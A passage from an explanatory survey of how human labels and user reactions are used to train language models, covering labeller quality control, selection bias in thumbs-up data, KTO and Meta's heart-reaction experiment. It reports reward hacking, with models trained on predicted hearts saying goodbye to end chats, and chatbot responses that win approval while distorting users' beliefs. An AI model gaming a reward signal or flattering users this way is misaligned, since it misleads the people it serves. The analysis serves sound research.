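Other researchers argue that a prompt can have several good answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses. A comparison would have kept only one. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when the wider federation formed.

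The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses. The result shows that people found most of the responses acceptable, not that groups with different outlooks each had their own favourite. It is still a reminder that a response can lose a comparison and be a good answer.

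Keeping disagreement in the training data also has drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using either the full split of votes or each annotator's own labels. Compared with training on majority labels, these methods reliably changed overall alignment with the annotators in only five of 16 comparisons. Models trained on the split of votes matched people better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones.

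Whether to keep a dissenting label depends on why the developer hired the labeller. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes labellers who extend the developer's own judgment, those who provide evidence, and those who have the authority to decide. A reviewer applying a written safety policy extends the developer's judgment, so dissent points to an error or an unclear rule. A specialist checking a drug dose provides evidence, and the developer should trust the people who are most often right. But labellers who represent the public on how a chatbot should discuss religion have the authority to decide, so removing those who disagree defeats the purpose of asking them. Labels produced by guessing or inattention are worth removing in all three cases.

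### Quality control

Developers can catch many problems before calculating any of these statistics. They usually start with a qualification test. *HREF* (2024) required annotators to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Someone guessing at random has about a 1% chance of passing. But the test doesn't show who can judge difficult pairs or who will stop trying once hired.

Hidden test questions address the second problem. The developer mixes items with known answers into the ordinary work and tracks how each labeller does. Judging a labeller takes a fair number of these questions. One who gets 42 of 50 right scores 84%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The questions also need answers that no reasonable person would dispute, or the test will penalise labellers for disagreeing with whoever wrote it.

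Giving a labeller the same item twice shows how consistent they are, which is most useful to know alongside how often they agree with others. A labeller who repeats their earlier choice 95% of the time but matches colleagues only 73% of the time has a stable standard that differs from their colleagues'. If they repeat their earlier choice only 73% of the time, they are probably making random errors. The developer should space the repeats far enough apart for people to forget their first answer. Reusing some items over several months also reveals drift, a gradual change in how people apply the rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and regular audits for drift.

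Timing checks are used to find people who work too fast to have read what they are labelling. In the DICES study, the median time per conversation was 120 seconds. Aroyo and colleagues calculated how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They removed 19 of the 123 people, including some who were suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Speed alone is weak evidence because practice makes people faster, and a labeller may be working quickly to meet a tight time limit.

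In a second review, another person checks a sample of finished labels. Reviewers who can see the original label may be inclined to accept it, so it is better if they judge the item before seeing that label. Reviewers can also ask labellers to explain their choices, which is often the quickest way to discover that someone has misread the instructions.

If several people label each item, a developer can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. The usual method dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to preference comparisons.

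1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each labeller's choices with the provisional answers. This gives a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they choose each label when the answer is A, B or a tie. It would show, for example, that someone calls a tie whenever the choice is hard.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to labellers who have been more accurate.
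4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

One accurate labeller can outweigh a majority of less accurate ones. Suppose one labeller who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two who are each right 70% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, there is a 62% chance that A is correct.

Huang and colleagues also point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Under their formula, a pair that splits reliable labellers evenly gets half the weight that a pair can get when they all agree. The approach has no outside source of truth, so if most labellers share a mistake, it will rate the few who got the item right as inaccurate.

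### Labellers who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Some labellers use a chatbot to do the work, so their clients don't get the human judgment they are paying for. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said this happened "all the time". One contractor who admitted using AI said they "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

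Other contractors check whether labellers have used AI. According to an internal document, they may not use AI themselves, or AI detection tools, which "are not reliable". They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They also may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. As a result, a contractor who writes like a chatbot without using one has no way to answer the accusation.

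Academic researchers have the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowdworkers, and 44% had noticed people using language models. The researchers mostly relied on style and speed to detect it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a study that disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. These measures make cheating slower but can't stop someone from consulting a chatbot on their phone.

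Labellers' use of AI is even harder to detect when the label is a click, because there is no writing style to examine. It can also make the data look better. If two labellers consult the same chatbot, they will agree more often, so kappa rises even though the developer is now measuring the chatbot's preferences. A sudden increase in agreement is therefore worth investigating.

Sabotage seems to be rarer. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

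A single labeller who deliberately gives bad labels probably does little damage across a large dataset. On the items they label, the damage depends on how many people vote. Three labellers who are each 84% accurate produce a correct majority 93% of the time. This falls to 84% if one of them chooses at random, and to 75% if that person always reverses their honest choice. If the developer buys only one label per item, there are no other votes to outweigh a bad one. Consistent reversal is easier to deal with than random choice, because the Dawid–Skene method can estimate that the labeller is usually wrong and count their vote for the other side, while random choices contain no information to recover.

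### Which check catches which fault

| Fault | Checks likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing or clicking at random | Timing, hidden test questions, repeated items | A qualification test taken months earlier |
| Having no real view | Repeated items | Timing, attention checks |
| Misreading the instructions | Second review, test questions on the rule in question | Repeated items, since the person misreads them the same way each time |
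| An unclear policy | Low agreement on one type of item, labellers' explanations | Timing, repeated items |
| Drift | The same test items every month | A single round of testing |
| Using AI | Timing, style of written comments | Agreement scores, test questions that a chatbot can answer |
| Deliberately bad choices | Hidden test questions, Dawid–Skene | Timing, repeated items if the person is consistent |
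| Different values | Comparing groups, with repeated items to confirm that views are stable | Majority voting, which hides the minority |
| A bias most labellers share | Test pairs with an independently verified answer | Agreement scores, majority voting, Dawid–Skene |

A bias that labellers share is the hardest fault to find, because comparing labellers only with each other will miss it. The developer has to build test items that expose the bias, such as a short correct response paired with a long one that contains an error, and have a specialist confirm the answer. If labellers who do well on other test questions keep choosing the long response, buying more of their labels will reinforce the mistake.

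## What users' reactions reveal about a response

A product's users have no guidelines, hidden test questions or second reviewer, so a developer has few ways to check their clicks. A thumbs-up is evidence of a good response only if the user noticed how good the response was, was able to judge it, cared enough to click, and meant the click as a verdict on that response.

### From a good response to a thumbs-up

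Some faults are very hard to notice when reading a response. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes an experiment in which researchers had a model plant errors in good responses. One error removed half a line from a database command, so that it would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. The shortened command looks as tidy as the original, so someone who rates the response before running the command will probably give it a thumbs-up.

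Many users also ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to judge whether a response is correct even after reading all of it. They may later find out it was wrong, but few will return to an old chat to change a thumbs-up.

Most users don't click at all. In Meta's data, which the next section examines, users reacted to about 0.1% of responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The reasons for not clicking included being unaware of the option (34.6%) and having no time or interest (26.9%). The survey recruited largely from people who had given feedback before, so ordinary users were probably less aware of the option at the time. Feedback forms also give people little reason to respond. Frik and colleagues point out that a line such as "your feedback will help improve the model" describes a benefit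 to the company. Users in their tests liked a short thank-you message, partly because it suggested someone would take the feedback seriously.

Finally, a click may be about something other than the response. The eBay users described earlier disagreed on whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rated the text or the whole feature. In a long chat, a user may click thumbs-up out of relief that the twentieth answer worked, and a developer who applies that rating to the whole conversation will also reward the 19 answers that failed.

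When users don't comment on a response, their silence is just as hard to interpret. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models and privately noted what they thought of each response. One person preparing for a trip received a checklist that they found generic and that overlooked the conference they were travelling to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Anyone reading the log would think the user was satisfied. Even leading models had trouble inferring the private notes from the conversations, so a developer can't rely on an AI judge to infer what users left unsaid. The study may overstate how much people hold back, since asking people for a reaction can prompt one they wouldn't otherwise have had.

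### How a worse response can win more approval

Satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates, and the difference can vary from one response to another. The results can therefore be biased, whereas if the people who click were a random sample of users, a low click rate would only make the results less precise.

Suppose 20,000 people ask why their printer won't connect. Half see response A, which solves the problem for 80% of them and ends by asking what happened. The people it doesn't help tend to stay in the chat, and some click thumbs-down. The other half see response B, which solves the problem for 60% and ends without a question. Most of the people it doesn't help close the window and ask someone else.

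| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 (1% of them) | 60 (1% of them) |
| Problem not solved | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 40 (2% of them) | 20 (0.5% of them) |
| Approval rate | 67% | 75% |

B fails twice as many people as A, yet its approval rate is eight points higher, at 75% compared with 67%. Collecting more clicks wouldn't help, because the rates would be the same with a million users.

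The arithmetic is simpler in odds, meaning the number of successes per failure:

odds of a thumbs-up = odds of satisfaction × (u / d)

Here u is the share of satisfied users who click and d is the share of dissatisfied users who click. Response A satisfies four users for each one it fails, but its u/d is 0.5, so it gets two thumbs-up for each thumbs-down. Response B satisfies only 1.5 users for each one it fails, but its u/d is 2, so it gets three. Comparing the approval rates of two responses is therefore safe only if u/d is about the same for both.

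The bias often runs the other way, with dissatisfied users clicking more. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a product where 34% of the feedback was positive, while a statistical correction put the true share of good responses at 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% is an estimate from an earlier publication describing the same correction method, so it shows how large the bias could be but doesn't establish its actual size.

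Nobody can recover the true quality from the clicks alone. A developer would see a 75% approval rate if 60% of users were satisfied and u/d was 2, if 75% were satisfied and u/d was 1, or if 86% were satisfied and u/d was 0.5. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated clicks on a public dataset, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method missed by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough prior figures for how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. Versions without those figures missed by 22 to 33 points. The method also relies on the assumption that dissatisfied users click more, so it would probably make the error worse for a response like B.

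A more direct remedy is to have labellers judge a random sample of responses, including those users didn't react to. The developer can then see how clicks relate to quality, at least on tasks that labellers can judge.

### What Claude users approve of

Users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of 563,612 rated interactions from late 2024 to November 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of conversation received a thumbs-up more or less often than that. The study, led by a researcher at Anthropic, concerns what it calls disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, a model might confirm that a user's relatives are conspiring against them, declare a partner a narcissist, or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

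The researchers used two models to classify the conversations so that they didn't have to read them themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human label. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rating of mild passes even when the human label is moderate, and the main results depend on that distinction.

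Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than the 79.8% baseline. This held across subjects, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

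Approval fell well below the baseline, however, when a conversation showed signs that the user had adopted the model's value judgment or acted on its advice in a way that conflicted with their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method partly causes this drop, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign of harm, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average approval, because most of them went on believing it and didn't see that anything had gone wrong.

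These results don't prove users prefer such responses, because nobody rated two versions of the same conversation and each thumb applied to a whole conversation. People who come to a chatbot for validation may also click thumbs-up more readily when they are satisfied, which would raise u/d and therefore approval even if they were no more satisfied than anyone else. But a developer who trains on thumbs will reinforce whatever gets approved, whichever explanation is right.

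Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Choosing from more candidates neither raised nor lowered the share of such answers much, whereas the thumbs data would suggest a rise.

### What users write next

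Many users who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down still react in their next message, by correcting the model, repeating the request or saying thanks. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies these reactions in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models that people used for free in return for sharing their logs. The LMSYS collection comes from Chatbot Arena, where many people came to test the models.

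Researchers labelled just over 100 conversations message by message and found that, later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

Jin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in newer conversations, where 57% of users' messages built on the previous task and only 2.9% retried or revised it. Better models and different definitions probably each explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short, whereas Jin and colleagues would probably count it as building on the task. A developer who treats every follow-up request as a complaint will penalise responses that made people want to continue.

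Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. Liu and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and randomly chosen prompts. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When they read examples, they found users praising a model for going along with an improper request. In the LMSYS logs, some users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. Training on praise would therefore reinforce some of the responses that screening is meant to catch.

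The toxicity difference was small, and the comparison relied on GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. In a test against the researchers' own labels, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Random mistakes would mix the groups and make the difference look smaller than it is, but the mistakes may not have been random.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini answer the original prompts again, either from scratch or using the user's complaint, and trained two small models on the results. Training on answers that used the complaint gave better scores than training on from-scratch answers to the same prompts in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. The researchers suggest that learning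 to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow precise instructions less closely.

### Do complaints help a model fix its mistakes?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its researchers collected 1,000 real complaints from chat logs. They removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan after the model had written it. Two models then revised each criticised response, once with the complaint and once without it. An AI judge decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint.

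| Model revising the response | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked an AI judge which of the two revisions was better overall in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that still had the problem. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which AI judges tend to favour.

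This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing result. They used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two kinds of new answer on the LMSYS prompts. The answer that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original prompt, but 48% when it was also given the complaint, which showed what the user wanted.

The two studies also measured different things. One measured whether a revision fixed a specific complaint, while the other scored the whole response with a reward model or a benchmark. A revision can add a missing chart label but make the explanation worse. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, using the complaint gave no overall advantage. Both results can be right if complaints identify particular faults well but rewriting a response to fix one sometimes damages the rest.

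The fix rates on real data were only weakly validated. When people reviewed 63 of the AI judge's decisions, the kappa between them was only 0.24. Another problem is that the judge assessed whether a revision did what the user asked, so a model that "corrected" a true statement at the user's request could count as having fixed it. The 34% and 54% figures depend on the same decisions about which revisions were fixed, so they are uncertain for the same reasons.

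The planted errors are firmer evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong. Kappa was 0.81 on these errors. The larger model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without. When only the revision made with feedback was right, the AI judge chose it 54.6% of the time. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback explaining how to correct it, and few real users are as well informed.

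The planted errors also show how useful a thumbs-down alone might be. In a smaller test, the researchers gave the models less and less information.

| Feedback | Larger model fixed | Smaller model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling both models only that something was wrong helped them, but much less than an explanation did. A real thumbs-down would probably help less than the second row suggests, because every response in this test contained an error.

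*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses follow-up messages without the rewriting or the separate judge. A model computes the probability of each word in an earlier response twice, once with the user's next message as context and once without. Suppose a user asked for a yes or no, got a full sentence, and complained. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words. Training then makes those words less likely and makes any words that gained probability more likely. An irrelevant follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

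The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The improvements are mostly modest, but they show that models can learn from ordinary complaints. The best use of a complaint may be to adjust only the part of the response it concerns.

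### When the user cannot see the result

Learning from users' reactions can fail badly when users don't know whether the model succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models work through simulated tasks by day and train each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In one experiment, the model was a customer service agent with access to a company's database. Another AI model played the customers, who saw only the conversation.

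A separate small model classified whether each customer's closing reaction clearly expressed approval. Its classifications were generally correct, but customers had often sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. As a result, 80% of the attempts accepted as lessons were failures. For the larger of the two agents, which had 1.7 billion parameters, only 47 of 232 lessons came from tasks it had actually completed.

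Users' approval tended to follow success in retail tasks but failure in airline tasks. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, it detected approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. Kongsilp notes that some airline tasks should end in a refusal. That may explain the reversal, since a customer who gets a refund against the rules has more reason to say thank you than one who is correctly turned down.

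Over 30 days of learning from users' reactions, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate on new tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Bad lessons explain at most part of this fall, because agents that learned only from real successes also dropped, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where agents that learned from real successes finished at 35% and those that learned from reactions at 2%.

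Polite reactions could be misleading even when users could see the result. In a simulated shop, customers knew whether the model had bought the right product, but some gave up politely. One left with nothing after writing "thank you so much for trying to help me". An early version of the reader treated this as full approval, so the failed attempt was used for training. Three of the five models trained this way almost entirely stopped buying products after the first night, having been trained on one to three such failures.

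Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. With this reader, four of five models did almost as well after two weeks as models that learned from the true outcome. But they were getting only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 they had lost most of their gains. Kongsilp couldn't establish why.

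The users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may be ruder, vaguer or quicker to leave. The models were also tiny by current standards, and three bad examples wouldn't ruin a model trained on millions of reactions at once. But more data wouldn't remove the problem, because thousands of customers can all be wrong about something none of them can see.

### Which tasks users can judge

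Users are good judges of a response when they can see the result or when success means giving them what they want. For many tasks, they can judge only part of the response.

| Task | What the user can judge | What the user often can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a list | Whether it follows the instructions | Very little |
| Writing an email | Tone, length, whether it says what they meant | How the recipient will take it |
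| Writing code | Whether it runs and gives the expected result | Security flaws, rare inputs that break it |
| Answering a factual question | Whether the answer is clear | Whether it is true |
| Giving medical or legal advice | Whether they understand it | Whether following it will hurt them |
| Changing a booking | What the model told them | What it changed in the database |
| Discussing a family conflict | Whether they feel heard | Whether the model has been fair to the other person |

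A developer can therefore use reactions to tune tone, length and format with some confidence, after checking for selection bias. For the last column, a thumbs-up is mostly evidence that the response was pleasant or convincing, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a specialist's review, a test that runs the code or a check of the database.

Some of these tasks become easier to judge with time. A traveller finds out at the airport whether the booking was right, and the regret that Sharma and colleagues observed came after users had sent the messages. Asking a random sample of users a few days later would catch some of these problems. Kongsilp suggests tracking what people do instead of what they say, because politeness doesn't stop them from returning a product or cancelling a booking. These actions are biased too, because people also return products that were exactly what they ordered.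 Someone who has come to hold a false belief may never return anything or complain, so the developer still has to pay a labeller to check the facts in those conversations.

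## Training a model on thumbs and emoji reactions

A thumbs-up rates a single response, but the Bradley–Terry formula requires two responses to the same prompt. Users rarely type exactly the same prompt, so the developer can't pair each liked response with a disliked one. Instead, the developer can train a classifier to predict users' reactions and use it as a reward model, or adjust the language model directly with a method that accepts single labelled responses.

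### A classifier that predicts the reaction

The classifier takes a conversation and a response and predicts the probability p that the user will react. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log(p) for a response that drew a reaction and −log(1 − p) for one that didn't, so the loss is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. Training the language model then uses p as the reward, like the score from any other reward model.

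The cause of a reaction is harder to identify when users react to single responses. Suppose users often send a heart when they say good night, and the model usually says good night back. The classifier can't easily separate the effect of the model's farewell from the effect of the user's good mood. In a preference comparison, both responses follow the same message, so the user's mood can't explain why one was preferred.

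In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested how much accuracy a model loses when trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of Anthropic's preference comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the crowdworker had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these responses was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and was marginal beyond 100,000 examples, so losing the pairs is a small problem for a developer with plenty of data. But paid crowdworkers had judged every pair, so the data lacked the selection bias of real reactions.

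### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs no separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO minimises the average of this loss over all labelled responses:

loss = λ_y − v(x, y)

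v(x, y) = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a liked response

v(x, y) = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a disliked response

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

- x is the prompt and y is the response.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this training began.
- r measures how far training has changed that probability. It is 0 for no change and about 0.69 if the probability has doubled.
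- z₀ is the reference point. It is the average of r over responses that the current model would write itself, which measures how far the model has moved overall.
- σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula.
- β controls how quickly that curve flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights on liked (desirable) and disliked (undesirable) responses, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss above zero.

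Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and r is 12. Then β(r − z₀) is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the user liked the response, the loss is 0.27, and training makes the response a little more likely. If the user disliked it, the loss is 0.73, and training makes it less likely.

The reference point discourages indiscriminate changes. If training made every cheerful response more likely just to raise the probability of one that a user liked, z₀ would rise along with r and the loss would hardly fall. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the developer estimates it by pairing each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same batch, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

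Responses whose r is far from z₀ also have little effect on the model in KTO training. With β at 0.1, a gap of 50 reduces a response's effect to less than 3% of its maximum. This helps if the label was a misclick, but it can prevent the model from learning from a correct label that is hard to learn. It offers no protection against sincere approval of a bad response, because users who like flattery approve of it consistently, which makes it easy for the model to learn.

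The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the liked responses is 1 to 1.5 times that of the disliked ones. With 100,000 liked responses and 900,000 disliked ones, λ_D would be between 9 and 13.5 if λ_U is 1. They suggest giving the disliked responses more total weight when avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones.

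### How KTO compares with pairwise methods

In the original tests, KTO did at least as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), the pairwise method described in the first section. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference comparison into one liked and one disliked response. KTO significantly beat DPO on two of three Llama models when the models had not first been trained on demonstrations, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. On a test of school mathematics, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% and one trained with DPO scored 40%. KTO still scored 50% when the model was trained on only one response from each pair.

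Later comparisons have been closer. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), KTO and DPO scored within about a point of each other on programming tests. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on one subject and tested them on another. After safety training on cybercrime prompts, OLMo-3-7B gave safe responses to 76% of prompts about violence with KTO and 58% with DPO. In a summarisation task, both methods lost about 30 points when Llama-3.1-8B moved from Reddit posts to news articles, while a reinforcement learning method that scored the model's own new responses lost only four.

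Researchers have also combined the two approaches to single labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes BCO, a successor to KTO that trains the language model through a binary classifier. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the best loss depends on the task.

These tests show that a developer can train on single labels without losing much, if anything. Their data came from preference comparisons, safety annotations or software tests, so they don't establish that users' clicks make good labels. Meta's experiment, however, used real reactions from its own product.

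### Meta's experiment with hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and attach a heart. Han and colleagues argue for training on these reactions because paid labellers follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what users want. They chose hearts because users gave enough of them, their meaning was clear, and users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. A user whose share of hearted responses on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

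That link is weak in practice because only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, and ten percentage points is about 100 times that rate. If hearts caused people to return, and the relationship held at such low rates, raising the overall rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

The researchers trained a small model, based on Llama 3 8B, on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They included extra hearted responses to make up 10% of the data, and labelled the rest 0. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time.

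It was even better at predicting how users would react to a whole model. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. This is the best evidence in the paper for using reactions, since a developer could estimate users' response to a new model before releasing it. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had also not trained any of those versions to attract hearts, and a prediction can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

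The classifier was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers kept those examples and relied on a separate safety reward.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three also used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model, both trained on annotators' comparisons. During training, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so a request for something dangerous went to the safety model and not to the heart predictor.

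Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Reasonable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
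| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, so it put the two gains in the right order but overestimated both. The 28% gain meant about 280 extra hearts per million prompts.

Users sent more hearts to a model that annotators would probably have liked slightly less. Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every reward score would change them without changing any prediction. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a more useful measure. A fall of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the most heavily trained version's response to the baseline's about 44% of the time, and a fall of 0.07 points means about 48%.

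The extra hearts came mainly from a change of tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers found no sign that people got better answers to factual questions.

Both versions trained on hearts also started ending conversations. Users often send a heart as they leave, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with a weight of 0.3 repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In another example, a response with a high predicted score answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, and it happened partly because the classifier had trouble distinguishing what caused a heart from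 what merely accompanied it, as farewells often did.

### How many prompts a live test needs

Hearts are so rare that a developer needs a very large A/B test to detect a change. The number of prompts needed for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reaction rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power).

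For a 10% relative rise from 0.1%, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0011. The rates differ by only 0.0001, so n is about 1.6 million for each version. A 5% rise would take about 6.4 million, because halving the difference roughly quadruples n. A 28% rise needs only about 230,000.

With a million prompts per version, Meta's test had about a 59% chance of detecting a 10% rise. The 95% interval for the 9.7% result runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so the true effect of the lower weight could be close to zero. The interval for the 28% result runs from about 19% to 37%.

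Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but treated every prompt as independent, although someone who sends one heart is more likely to send another. If each user wrote ten prompts and reactions from the same user had a correlation of 0.05, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. Detecting a 10% rise would then take about 2.4 million prompts per version, and Meta's 9.7% result would no longer be statistically significant.

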